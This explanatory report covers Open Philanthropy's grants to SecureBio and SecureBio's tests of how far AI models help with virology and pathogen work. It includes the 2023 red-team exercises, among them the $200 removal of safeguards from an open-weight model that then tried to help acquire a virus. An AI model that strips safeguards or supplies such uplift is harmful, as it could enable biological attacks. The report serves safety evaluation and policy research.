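# Open Philanthropy's grants to SecureBio and SecureBio's work on AI and biological risk

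## The grants and the reasons given for them

SecureBio is a US nonprofit that works to prevent catastrophic pandemics, especially deliberate ones. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, co-founded it. Open Philanthropy has been one of its main funders since 2022. Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

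Esvelt became known for the CRISPR gene drive, a genetic change engineered to spread through a wild population. According to SoGive's *Call notes with SecureBio*, he then began to worry about how unprepared the world was for biological threats that grow exponentially. The notes record a January 2024 conversation between two SecureBio managers and SoGive, which advises large donors. SecureBio grew out of a plan called Delay, Detect, Defend. To delay an attack, companies that make synthetic DNA would screen their orders. Esvelt also co-founded SecureDNA, which works on that screening. Longterm Wiki's *SecureBio* describes SecureDNA as legally separate from SecureBio. Detection means spotting a pathogen early, even one that nobody has seen before. At the time of the SoGive call, defence meant research on germicidal ultraviolet light, in case a pathogen got past the other measures.

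SecureBio now has two divisions. SecureBio Detection, formerly called the Nucleic Acid Observatory, sequences genetic material in samples such as wastewater to look for signs of an outbreak. SecureBio AI evaluates AI models.

SecureBio works on AI because much biological knowledge is dual-use, which means it serves beneficial research but could also help someone cause harm. A graduate student can use a model to learn why an experiment keeps failing, and so can a person with worse intentions. How much this matters depends on what that person could have done without the model. Researchers use the term uplift for how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the other resources they would have had, such as a search engine. Measuring uplift directly requires a trial with human participants. *Latest from the FMF*, an update from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers,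 describes the design of one such trial, in which novices attempt a multi-step laboratory procedure, one group with a leading AI model and the other with only the internet. In January 2024, SecureBio's managers told SoGive that AI could not yet engineer drastically new threats. They had built a team to find out when it could.

### The grant record

Open Philanthropy published six grants to SecureBio between 2022 and 2025.

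| Date | Amount | Programme | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $1,420,937 over three years | Biosecurity | Research on reducing risks from advanced biotechnology |
| August 2023 | $570,000 | Biosecurity | A project on pathogen early warning, led by Jeff Kaufman |
| November 2024 | $4,000,000 over three years | Biosecurity | General support |
| February 2025 | $3,430,000 | Biosecurity | Nucleic Acid Observatory: more sequencing, and research on early-warning systems |
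| March 2025 | $37,000 | Risks from advanced AI | A study of how a group of experts performs on SecureBio's virology test |
| March 2025 | $18,550 | Global catastrophic risks (the wider portfolio) | An online dashboard of leading AI models' results on biology tests |
| **Total** | **$9,476,487** | | |

Open Philanthropy originally listed the early-warning grant at $340,000 and updated the amount to $570,000 in October 2024.

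The grants total about $9.48 million. AI evaluation is the stated purpose of only the two March 2025 grants, which total $55,550, or 0.6% of the money. Early detection received $4 million ($570,000 plus $3,430,000), or 42%. General support makes up another 42%, and the 2022 research grant the remaining 15%.

Open Philanthropy was almost certainly a more significant backer of SecureBio's AI work than the 0.6% figure suggests, because a nonprofit can spend general support on whatever it thinks most useful, including AI evaluation. In the January 2024 conversation, SecureBio's managers told SoGive that the AI work cost $700,000 every six months, a rate at which $55,550 would cover about two weeks. They said they were paying for the work out of core funds, which would last until March or April of that year.

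Between 0.6% and 58% of the $9.48 million could have gone to AI. The upper figure, $5.48 million, adds all of the general support and all of the 2022 research grant to the 0.6%. Including the research grant is reasonable because SecureBio's *AI and Biotechnology Risks* lists two papers on language models and access to dangerous biology from 2023, within the period the grant covered, though Open Philanthropy's description of the grant doesn't mention AI. It is hard to narrow the range much further without SecureBio's internal accounts. The general support was $4 million over three years, or $1.33 million a year. The AI work was already costing $1.4 million a year in early 2024, so SecureBio would have needed other money for it even if it had spent all of the general support on AI.

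The published total may be too low. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) that its grants database generally leaves out money it advises on behalf of donors other than Good Ventures. He wrote that those donors accounted for about 15% of the funds Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, and that the organization might retire the database.

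Ben Mueller, SecureBio's executive director, and Seth Donoughe, its director of AI, report in *SecureBio AI* (2026), a review of the AI team's 2025, that they "secured a multi-year Coefficient Giving grant", which let them plan further ahead and hire. They give no amount or date, and the public record does not show which grant they mean. They may mean the general support of November 2024, which runs for three years and had its first full year in 2025; by February 2026 they would naturally have used the funder's new name even for an older grant. Or they may mean a new grant, since they list it among the achievements of 2025 in a review that covers only the AI team. A new AI grant would not have been unusual, as the funder's technical AI safety team made more than 200 grants that year, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The public record contains no grant to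 SecureBio dated 2026.

Open Philanthropy has separately funded Esvelt's research group at MIT, Sculpting Evolution, for longer than it has funded SecureBio. In March 2019 it gave the MIT Media Lab $1 million over two years for his research on global catastrophic risks, global health and animal welfare. It gave a second $1 million in March 2021, which it described as being for biosecurity. The largest grant, $2,648,881 over three years, followed in December 2022 and was mainly for early detection of biological threats. A later gift of $264,000, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Massachusetts Institute of Technology Media Lab General Support*, brought the total to MIT to $4.91 million. Open Philanthropy also supported the group's work through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that collaborated with the group, with four listed grants totalling $451,571 and a further $100,000.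 In total, about $5.46 million went towards Esvelt's academic research, on top of the $9.48 million for SecureBio.

### What the funder has said about its reasons

Open Philanthropy published very little about why it made these grants. For the largest, *SecureBio — General Support* has one substantive sentence, which says that SecureBio develops technologies and policy proposals against catastrophic pandemics. It doesn't explain why Open Philanthropy chose to fund that work. On the early-warning project, Open Philanthropy wrote that early-warning systems are an important tool in preparing for outbreaks. It wrote that the grant to the Nucleic Acid Observatory was meant to let the observatory "scale up its sequencing efforts" and carry out research and development.

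One of the smallest grants has the fullest explanation. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* justifies the $37,000 by the need for a better comparison. SecureBio had compared AI models with virologists working alone, and a score from a group of experts working together would put the models' abilities in context. This is sensible, because colleagues in a laboratory know different things, and a model might beat every specialist separately but still fall short of what a few of them could work out together. SecureBio hoped that the result would inform discussion of how the life sciences handle dual-use technologies.

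None of these explanations covers why Open Philanthropy chose SecureBio over other groups, what it expected the money to achieve, or how it would judge success. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, an open call for biosecurity projects that closed on 11 May 2026, gives a broader argument. It is good evidence of how the funder reasons now, but because it came more than a year after the last grant in the table, it is weak evidence of the funder's reasons in 2022 or 2024.

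Coefficient Giving expects AI and biotechnology to advance at unprecedented speed in the coming years. AI could transform human health, but Coefficient Giving said when it announced the call in April that AI could also lower the barriers for people seeking novel biological weapons. The call lists terrorists, states and AI agents among those who might acquire such weapons. Coefficient Giving considers it urgent to build tests and safeguards because they need to be in place before a serious incident. It expected to direct more than $100 million to biosecurity in 2026.

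It had two priorities where AI and biology meet. One was safeguards that can detect or deter misuse, along with people to try to break them. The other was evaluations "credible enough to unambiguously prompt action if they trigger". An example was a "rule-in" evaluation of whether AI can help experts with especially dangerous work. A positive result on such an evaluation would be strong evidence that the danger is real. Existing studies had looked mostly at novices.

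That standard is hard to meet. A high score on a set of questions can alarm people without obliging anyone to act, and a sceptic can reply that answering questions is different from doing the work. Mueller and Donoughe make a similar concession. They call it an open question how benchmark performance translates into changes in real-world risk, and they make it a focus of their plans for 2026. At least on paper, SecureBio AI and its funder want the same kind of evidence.

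SecureBio Detection fits the 2026 priorities less well. Coefficient Giving placed detection by metagenomic sequencing (reading all the genetic material in a sample without choosing targets in advance) outside its core priorities, and warned applicants that it was much less likely to fund such work. Yet this is the Nucleic Acid Observatory's method, and early detection had received 42% of the recorded money. Two months before the call closed, Coefficient Giving had also listed detection systems that work for any pathogen as one of the four pillars of its plan against engineered biological catastrophes, and the call invited proposals to lobby governments for sustained funding of such systems. Coefficient Giving gave no explanation. It may have come to think that governments should pay for detection, or it may have preferred to deal outside an open call with the groups it already supported.

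### Who paid for the Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known product of SecureBio's AI work is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a 322-question test of practical troubleshooting in virology laboratories, published in April 2025. Although Open Philanthropy's grants to SecureBio were large, the record points mainly to another source of support for the test. The Frontier Model Forum reports that it supported the VCT's development through its work with the AI Safety Fund.

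AI developers and philanthropists set up that fund in late 2023 with more than $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists as contributors the developers Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and philanthropic partners "such as" Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard and McGovern foundations. Open Philanthropy is not named. The words "such as" mean there may have been other donors, but there is no evidence that Open Philanthropy was one.

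The only VCT work that Open Philanthropy demonstrably paid for was the study of experts working as a group, and it awarded that grant just a month before the VCT came out. Its general support began five months before publication and may well have covered some salaries late in the test's development. The 2022 research grant may have helped earlier. Open Philanthropy can therefore claim credit for sustaining the organisation that built the test, and for the group study. The documented funding for the test's development came from the AI Safety Fund, so companies whose models the VCT measures helped pay for it.

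The fund also chose SecureBio from over 100 applicants as one of 11 grantees that shared more than $5 million. SecureBio's project concerned tests of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. By the end of 2025, SecureBio had several sources of money besides Open Philanthropy's successor. Mueller and Donoughe list several grants from the Forum, including one for research on operational security, as well as licence fees from AI developers, a research contract with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and a share in a contract with the European Union's AI Office.

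### Reviews of the grants

Neither Open Philanthropy nor anyone else appears to have published an assessment of what these grants achieved. In Open Philanthropy's annual post reviewing 2024, Berger gave biosecurity a short paragraph and singled out a different grantee. He also wrote that the technical AI safety team had spent roughly $25 million on benchmarks for AI agents, and that governments and AI developers were already using some of them to measure whether AI could assist with cyberattacks and the creation of pandemics. He did not name the projects, so SecureBio may or may not have been among them, but the two small AI grants in the table date from March 2025, after the year he was reviewing.

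Outside donors have judged SecureBio favourably, but these are judgements of the organisation, not of Open Philanthropy's grants to it. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, recommended SecureBio to donors. Founders Pledge's *SecureBio* bases the case on how unprepared the world is for the next pandemic. Its *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* lists SecureBio among the organisations that Founders Pledge has vetted and funded. The list highlights early detection and briefings for policymakers but does not mention AI evaluation. Giving What We Can, which guides donors towards effective charities, reports that another adviser, Longview Philanthropy, has made a grant to SecureBio. Giving What We Can says it does not evaluate individual charities itself.

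The record of the January 2024 call is still the most informative outside document on the AI work. SecureBio's managers told SoGive that extra donations would do the most good in AI evaluation. When asked who would do the work if SecureBio did not exist, they said that Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, and the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had similar projects. They argued that there was still a gap because AI companies might rely on in-house safety teams, which they said face more internal friction than outside evaluators do. The managers were raising money at the time. SoGive reported that other biosecurity experts agreed with them that most of biotechnology lacks a security mindset, but it did not report any such agreement with their case on AI.

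## Early exercises with chatbots, and the dispute over them

Esvelt and his colleagues at MIT and SecureBio published two papers on language models in 2023. For each, they ran a short exercise to test how much chatbots would help someone who wanted to cause a pandemic. The models they used are now obsolete, but the exercises still matter because policy papers relied on the first and critics of both raised an objection that every later study has had to address.

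### The two exercises

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes the first exercise, which took place in an MIT course. Three groups of three or four people without scientific training had one hour, during which they could use GPT-4 (for up to 25 questions), GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard, several open-source models, and search engines on their own devices. At the end, each group described what it had learned and how much coaxing the chatbots had needed. Nobody scored the groups. Soice, Rocha and colleagues compared the chatbots' suggestions with what an expert would have recommended and thought most of them sound, though the chatbots had missed at least one important obstacle.

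Soice and colleagues concluded that language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as they are credibly identified". This prediction was conditional, and they thought none of the agents the chatbots had suggested was both within an amateur's reach and especially likely to cause a pandemic. They also wrote that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through the whole process. They called their work a qualitative classroom exercise and said they published it because the results worried them. They recommended screening all synthetic DNA, removing the riskiest publications from training data, and having outside specialists examine new models before release, work that SecureBio later took up itself.

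The acknowledgements name no funder. Soice and Esvelt both listed SecureBio among their affiliations. Open Philanthropy was then funding SecureBio and Esvelt's group at MIT, so its money may well have paid for some of their time. There is no record of a grant for the exercise itself.

The second exercise concerned open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model privately and retrain it. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and then publishes its weights.

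The researchers recruited 17 people from around Boston, ranging from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, and gave them one to three hours to work out how to obtain a dangerous virus. The researchers had chosen this virus partly because they thought it unlikely to cause a severe pandemic today. The participants questioned two versions of Llama-2-70B, a Meta model that was then the largest with public weights. One version had Meta's safeguards. Outside developers had removed the safeguards from the other, and the researchers had trained it further on virology papers.

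The researchers told participants to make their pretended bad intentions obvious, and 11 of the 17 did so throughout. They gave this instruction because a future model with reliable safeguards would refuse every dangerous request, while a model from 2023 would refuse only the blatant ones. If participants made only blatant requests, the 2023 model could stand in for the future one.

The safeguarded version almost always refused to help, while the stripped version almost always tried to. The researchers checked the chat logs against a private list of the information needed. Nobody had obtained all of it, though one person came very close. Where participants had missed something, the researchers questioned the stripped model themselves and found it could supply the answer. By their account, it could take a user through the easiest route in 30 minutes if the user could recognise and ignore its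 mistakes. That condition was hard to meet, as participants lost considerable time to false answers and invented references.

Removing the safeguards had cost about $200, compared with roughly $5 million to train the original model. Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models would give more people the ability to acquire pandemic agents, however good the safeguards were at release. They proposed that developers who release weights, or fail to secure them, should be liable for catastrophic damage and carry insurance against it.

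In this case the acknowledgements do name a funder, Open Philanthropy. It was therefore paying for AI work in Esvelt's circle well over a year before its two small AI grants to SecureBio. The authors don't identify the grant, and since they worked at both MIT and SecureBio, it could have gone to either.

### The missing control group

Neither exercise had a control group of people who attempted the same task without the chatbot. In a trial that has one, researchers assign people to the two groups at random, so that the biologists don't all end up in the same group. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift.

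Researchers who test only people using a chatbot can't tell whether it helped them. Suppose 12 of 40 novices complete a planning task with a chatbot, a rate of 30%. If only 2 of another 40 succeed with a search engine alone, or 5%, the chatbot has multiplied the success rate by six. If 12 succeed, it has made no difference. If 18 succeed, or 45%, it has lowered the success rate, perhaps because people wasted time looking for references that don't exist.

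Even the last case was possible in 2023, given how much time the hackathon participants wasted on false answers. Participants in both exercises could also search the web, which makes it even harder to isolate what the chatbots contributed. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research and wrote that Soice and colleagues had left out "a critical baseline", the comparison with information from sources such as the internet. But a control group would not have been enough to fix the classroom exercise, because with only three teams, chance alone could easily have produced a difference.

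Gopal and colleagues made one comparison, between the model with its safeguards and the model without them. This is good evidence that safeguards don't survive the release of weights, but it can't show whether the model without safeguards was more useful than a library.

Both exercises also stopped at planning, a limitation that a control group would not have fixed. Axios' *Another AI threat* (2023), published shortly after the first paper, cautioned that identifying or designing a virus on a screen is different from making one in a laboratory and releasing it.

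### The argument over the evidence

In late 2023 a pseudonymous critic published a long online essay arguing that research on this subject was closer to advocacy than to science. The critic started from a policy paper by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, which warned that some highly capable models might be too dangerous to release openly. The critic then followed up every source the paper cited on biological risk.

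The essay proposed two tests for such evidence. Researchers should show that a model provides information people can't easily get elsewhere, and that a lack of information is a serious obstacle to making a biological weapon. If the real obstacles are equipment, materials and practical skill, a model that explains biology better makes little difference. According to the critic, the sources passed neither test. Some were background reading, and others were public statements by AI companies based on data that outsiders could not see. The only experimental evidence was the classroom exercise.

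The critic was right about the state of the evidence in 2023. One author of the hackathon paper, who was not speaking for the whole team, conceded the main methodological point, that a search-engine control would have made the study substantially more rigorous. The team had discussed including one but decided against it. The author agreed that without this control, the paper did not show that the open models of the time significantly raised the risk from non-experts. Peppin and colleagues report that the first controlled studies, by RAND and OpenAI, found no statistically significant uplift from the models they tested.

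The critic was less fair to the policy paper, which stated in a footnote that it did not claim existing models were already too risky. When a reader pointed this out, the critic admitted paying too little attention to the difference between current and future models. The critic still objected that the paper asked for action soon while describing the danger in terms of models that might be far off. That objection has some force, but governments often have to prepare for a risk before anyone can measure it.

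The author who replied conceded nothing about future models, arguing that language models are useful because they work as cheap experts. A newcomer to a laboratory has many questions about which procedure to use and how to check that it worked, and would once have taken them to a senior student. The author added that anyone confident that models won't help with weapons should also be willing to bet that they will have almost no effect on pharmaceutical research within three to ten years.

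This is a good argument, but it relies very little on the hackathon. The critic had already complained that testing a weak current model adds little if the case rests on what future models will be able to do. The author largely accepted this and explained that the team had wanted to make the point clearer to policymakers. That is a reasonable aim, but Gopal and colleagues wrote in their abstract that their "results suggest" what future models will do, when their results were mainly about safeguards.

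Gopal and colleagues expected models to become much more capable, and that part of their forecast has since come true. In 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, reached frontier-level performance, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). General performance doesn't show whether such models give novices significant help with dangerous biology.

The critic also pointed out a problem in the paper's revision. Readers of the first version had complained that the researchers trained a model on published virology papers and then criticized it for knowing virology. In the revised version, Gopal and colleagues wrote that the extra training had not appreciably improved the model, but they reported no test comparing the model with and without it. They may well be right, but nobody outside the team can check.

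Secrecy made this worse, because the researchers withheld the checklist and most of the chat logs for fear of helping someone cause harm. They offered to consider requests for more of the logs case by case. A SecureBio employee defended the field on similar grounds, saying that people who work on biological risk are persuaded partly by evidence they can't share. The critic replied that an organisation that wants new laws based on secret evidence should hold itself to an unusually high standard, and should pay people who disagree with it to examine its reasoning. That seems right, and a control group would have been an easy first step, because researchers can publish the score of a search-only group without revealing anything dangerous.

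### The argument over the money

The essay's most serious charge was against Open Philanthropy, which had funded SecureBio, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several other organisations in the same chain of citations. The critic thought Open Philanthropy might have sincerely wanted to find out whether open models were dangerous, but through an oversight paid for studies that couldn't settle the question. Or it might have wanted, and got, research to cite in support of a policy it already favoured. The critic allowed that the truth might lie somewhere in between.

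A post titled *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk* brought the charge to the effective altruism movement, with which Open Philanthropy is closely associated. One commenter was unsure whether the charge was true, but thought the funding mattered far more than the quality of any single paper. The commenter thought Open Philanthropy didn't deserve the movement's support if it was either careless or disingenuous.

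Another reader of the essay replied that Open Philanthropy had also funded research that reached the opposite conclusion. The reader cited Montague (2023), who argued in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* that only well-resourced groups deliberately trying to do harm could produce a biological agent with very severe consequences. On that view, governments should focus less on restricting access to biotechnology and more on detecting large weapons programmes.

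This rejoinder is weaker than it looks. Its claim about the funding rests on the commenter's word, because the paper's archive listing names no funder. According to a different commenter, Montague had a post at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Open Philanthropy had supported. The rejoinder also accused the critic of overlooking the paper, but the essay had approvingly described a paper with a very similar argument by a researcher at that institute, probably the same paper. A funder can also pay for one dissenting paper while giving most of its money to people who share its views.

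Nobody in the dispute produced evidence that Open Philanthropy had asked for a particular result. An employee of another research organisation it funded could recall only one project for which the funder had asked for specific work. More likely, a funder worried about engineered pandemics supports people who share the worry, and those people are quicker to design a demonstration of the danger than a test that might disprove it.

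The critic went too far in suggesting that no step in the research could have produced a reassuring answer. If the stripped model had failed to supply the information on the checklist during the hackathon, that would have been mildly reassuring. The milder complaint, that Open Philanthropy paid for a study that could not answer the central question, is still valid. By March 2025 Open Philanthropy was paying SecureBio specifically for a better human comparison, though there is no sign that the critique prompted that grant.

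### Influence in Washington

The essay appeared within weeks of a Politico report on Open Philanthropy's influence over AI policy. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the report for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three worked for the senators leading on AI legislation under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer. A fourth, in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, had come directly from OpenAI. Critics feared that the network's focus on long-term risks would distract Congress from more immediate rules for technology companies, and many of Politico's sources saw a conflict of interest. The arrangement was legal because a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay such salaries.

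Lazzaro does not name SecureBio or Esvelt, discuss biosecurity policy, or include a response from Open Philanthropy. The account is evidence of the funder's reach in AI policy generally, but it does not support the idea that the fellows promoted Esvelt's papers.

In 2023 Esvelt used ChatGPT to prepare a demonstration of biological risk, which a colleague took to a White House meeting, according to Dance, in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*. After President Biden's executive order on AI, SecureBio also sent recommendations to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, asking it to cover biological risks from language models and specialised design tools in its guidance on managing AI risk.

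RAND had influence too. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that RAND's president, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed export controls and a forthcoming White House action. It also notes that others have called Matheny a luminary of effective altruism. But RAND also ran one of the controlled studies that found no significant uplift. That study is better evidence than Montague's paper that people in this network could publish a reassuring result.

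## Tests that compare models with human experts

Neither of the 2023 exercises produced a score for people working without a chatbot. For the VCT, SecureBio had virologists answer questions without AI so that it could compare their advice on laboratory problems with a model's. This comparison doesn't measure uplift, because none of the virologists used a model, but later studies of uplift could build on it.

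### How SecureBio built and marked the VCT

SecureBio developed the test with researchers from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and a Brazilian university, with support from the AI Safety Fund. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes the process. The team recruited virologists, partly at a scientific conference. Each had at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was almost six years. Sixty-eight of them wrote more than 500 questions about problems from their own laboratory work. A typical question describes an experiment, often with an image, and the task is to work out what went wrong or what to do next.

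Other experts reviewed and edited each question, and the writers and reviewers did not know each other's identities. Non-experts then tried to answer the questions by searching the web, and the team discarded any they could answer. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. The team also excluded general laboratory biology and a small amount of virology it considered too hazardous.

Each question comes with four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false one, so someone who judges five out of six statements correctly gets no credit for the question.

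Virologists named their strongest areas and received questions from those areas. Their scores formed the expert baseline, which is used to interpret a model's score. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question. They could use the internet and anything else except language models and colleagues.

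### Scores from 2025 to 2026

In April 2025 SecureBio reported that the experts had averaged 22.1%, while the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8% on the whole test. Those figures aren't quite comparable because each expert answered only a selection of the questions, so SecureBio also compared the models with each expert on the questions that expert had answered. By this measure o3 beat 94% of the experts, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 81%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat 75%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had released more than a year earlier, in February 2024, had already beaten the median expert.

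The best scores rose by about ten points over the next 14 months. In April 2026 SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 before its release, and the model scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had been the first model to outscore all the experts. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model that OpenAI gave to a limited group of organisations in June 2026 scored about 54%.

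A model can get almost half the questions wrong and still beat every expert, in large part because the marking is all-or-nothing. Suppose every question had six statements and errors were independent. A virologist who judged each statement correctly 78% of the time would get a whole question right 0.78⁶ of the time, or about 22.5%. A model that judged each statement correctly 90% of the time would score 0.90⁶, or about 53%. A gap of 12 points on single statements becomes a gap of about 30 points on whole questions. The real test is more complicated, but the example shows why a score near 50% can reflect very good judgement.

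Some of the models' answers that were marked wrong may be correct. Each answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and SecureBio found a few questions on which the models consistently disagreed with the key. It was also surprised by how poorly individual experts identified their field's consensus. It attributes the models' success to training data that contain the views of many specialists, which makes a model work somewhat like a crowd.

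SecureBio has since revised the test. In an addition to Donoughe's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* (2026), Ben Mueller announced that VCT-2 was coming soon. VCT-2 is probably the 279-question version, dated July 2026, that the AI developer Reflection used in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection ran only the 107 questions without images, on which experts had averaged 21.1%. Among the 13 open models it compared, GLM-5.2 came first with 56.4%, and Reflection's own Beam scored 52%. Scores on this subset aren't comparable with scores on the full test, but they show that people can now download models that score more than twice as high as experts on these questions. Gopal and colleagues had shown in 2023 that someone can cheaply strip the safeguards from a downloaded model.

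### The three later question tests

SecureBio later built three more tests, all text-only, and has not published their questions. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine laboratory work. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers practical work with pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially open to misuse. World Class Bio covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, and its questions require written answers. Graders check each answer against a list of points it must contain and errors it must avoid.

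| Test | Questions | Expert baseline | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | Mean of 22.1% | 52.0% | About 54% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | Median below 33% | 56.2% | About 60% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 (July 2026 version) | Median below 31% | 64.7% | Not in SecureBio's summary |
| World Class Bio | 96 | Mean below 14% | 53.2% | 68% |

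The World Class Bio result is the most impressive of these. The test has no list of answers to choose from, so the models' scores cannot come from skill at picking from a list, which might explain their results on the other tests. Their lead over the experts is also larger than on the VCT.

Some comparisons are unreliable because a model that refuses to answer a question gets a lower raw score even if it could have answered correctly. Anthropic's Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the human pathogen questions. On the few it answered, it did better than GPT-5.5, according to SecureBio, but those questions may have been easier than the rest.

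### The group study and the dashboard

The $37,000 grant for the group study, one of the two AI grants of March 2025, matters more than you would expect from its size. If models do well because they work like a crowd, the obvious test is to compare them with groups of people.

The earlier example can be extended to three virologists who each judge a statement correctly 78% of the time and decide by majority vote. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 88% of the time, and the group gets about 45% of six-statement questions right, double the individual score and slightly above o3's result. Real colleagues share some blind spots, so they would probably gain less from voting, though they might gain more from discussing the problem. A laboratory with several virologists could plausibly have matched the best model of April 2025.

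The study's outcome is unclear. Mueller and Donoughe mention neither a group score nor a dashboard in their review of 2025, and SecureBio's 2026 assessments compare models with individual experts. The VCT has a public leaderboard, which may or may not be the dashboard that Open Philanthropy funded. That dashboard was supposed to cover biology tests in general.

### Reception

TIME was the first to report the results, in Chow's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*. Chow reported that the researchers had sent the results to the major AI developers months earlier. OpenAI said it had added safeguards against biological misuse to its newest models. Anthropic had included VCT results in its reports on recent models but proposed no specific measures in response, and Google declined to comment.

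Elon Musk's company xAI acknowledged the research in a risk management framework and wrote that it would "potentially utilize" certain safeguards. In *An Expert Virology Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety, which helped to build the test, credited the paper with new safeguards at xAI. That is a stronger claim than the wording Chow quotes.

Mueller and Donoughe report that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's tests in reports on major models or in risk frameworks. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security cited the VCT at a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee hearing in December 2025 as evidence that some models now outperform expert virologists. In her written testimony, *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* (2025), she asked Congress to fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to use such tests to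 track the benefits and risks of AI in biology. She also noted that models still fell short of experts on other tests.

### Whether a high score means real-world help

The main objection to all these tests is that a high score does not necessarily mean a model would help anyone do harm. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, point out that experts write the questions in technical language, yet people often read the scores as predictions of how useful a model would be to novices. A novice may not know what to ask, and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Hong and colleagues also argue that such tests leave out the hands-on skill laboratory work requires, citing a critique published by the research group Epoch AI (Ho and Berg, 2025).

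SecureBio accepts that the VCT does not measure hazardousness as such, since the methods it covers are used daily in beneficial research, and that asking such detailed questions already takes some expertise. But it argues that manuals, tutorials and the models themselves can take a beginner far enough to get stuck, and that the VCT covers the problems virologists think beginners are most likely to get stuck on. This is a plausible claim about how beginners behave, but the VCT can't confirm it because the test didn't include beginners.

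Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott drew a much bolder conclusion in AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025). They argued that public access to such models increases biological risk by orders of magnitude, because only a few hundred people have trained in the top virology programmes, while hundreds of millions can use a chatbot. This calculation works only if expert advice is the main thing would-be attackers lack. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs a year in biological and biomedical sciences, yet biological attacks are still extremely rare.

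Hendrycks and Hiscott also complained that AI companies were starting to set their thresholds for concern so high that a real virologist, who could do a great deal of damage, would fall below them. But a virologist who scores 22% can also do the laboratory work, which the test doesn't measure, while a chatbot with the same score, or even twice that, can only advise someone else.

Mueller and Donoughe have said they are unsure how SecureBio's scores relate to real-world risk. Transformer quotes Anthropic as similarly "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift".

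### Trials with novices

Controlled trials are the best way to find out whether language models make people more capable of biological attacks, an effect known as uplift. RAND's 2024 study compared attack plans that people wrote with and without a language model, and found no significant uplift. It is now mainly of historical interest because the models were much weaker. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's later trials found notable uplift for novices planning how to acquire biological weapons, but they criticise earlier uplift studies for having as few as 8 to 10 participants. Two larger studies followed in 2026.

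SecureBio took part in the first of these, with the AI data company Scale AI. Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 novices for computer-based tasks. Ten of them, mostly from the humanities and social sciences, worked through questions from SecureBio's tests and others, alternately with access to leading models and with only the internet. The other 47 could program, and most of them did one longer task under one of the two conditions.

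On the VCT, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. On the human pathogen test, novices scored 41.3% with models and 10.4% without, while experts scored 31.0%. Experts outscored novices with models only on molecular biology, by 32.5% to 25.3%. Zhang and colleagues say models made novices 4.16 times more accurate overall, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high.

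The study is strong evidence that models help novices answer written questions, and weaker evidence that novices with AI outperform experts. Novices had up to 90 minutes for each VCT question, at least three times as long as the experts had, and the results on the question tests come from ten people. Novices also failed to use much of the models' ability. On the molecular biology test, models working alone scored 49.2%, almost twice as much as novices who had models to help them. This gap may well be larger in a laboratory.

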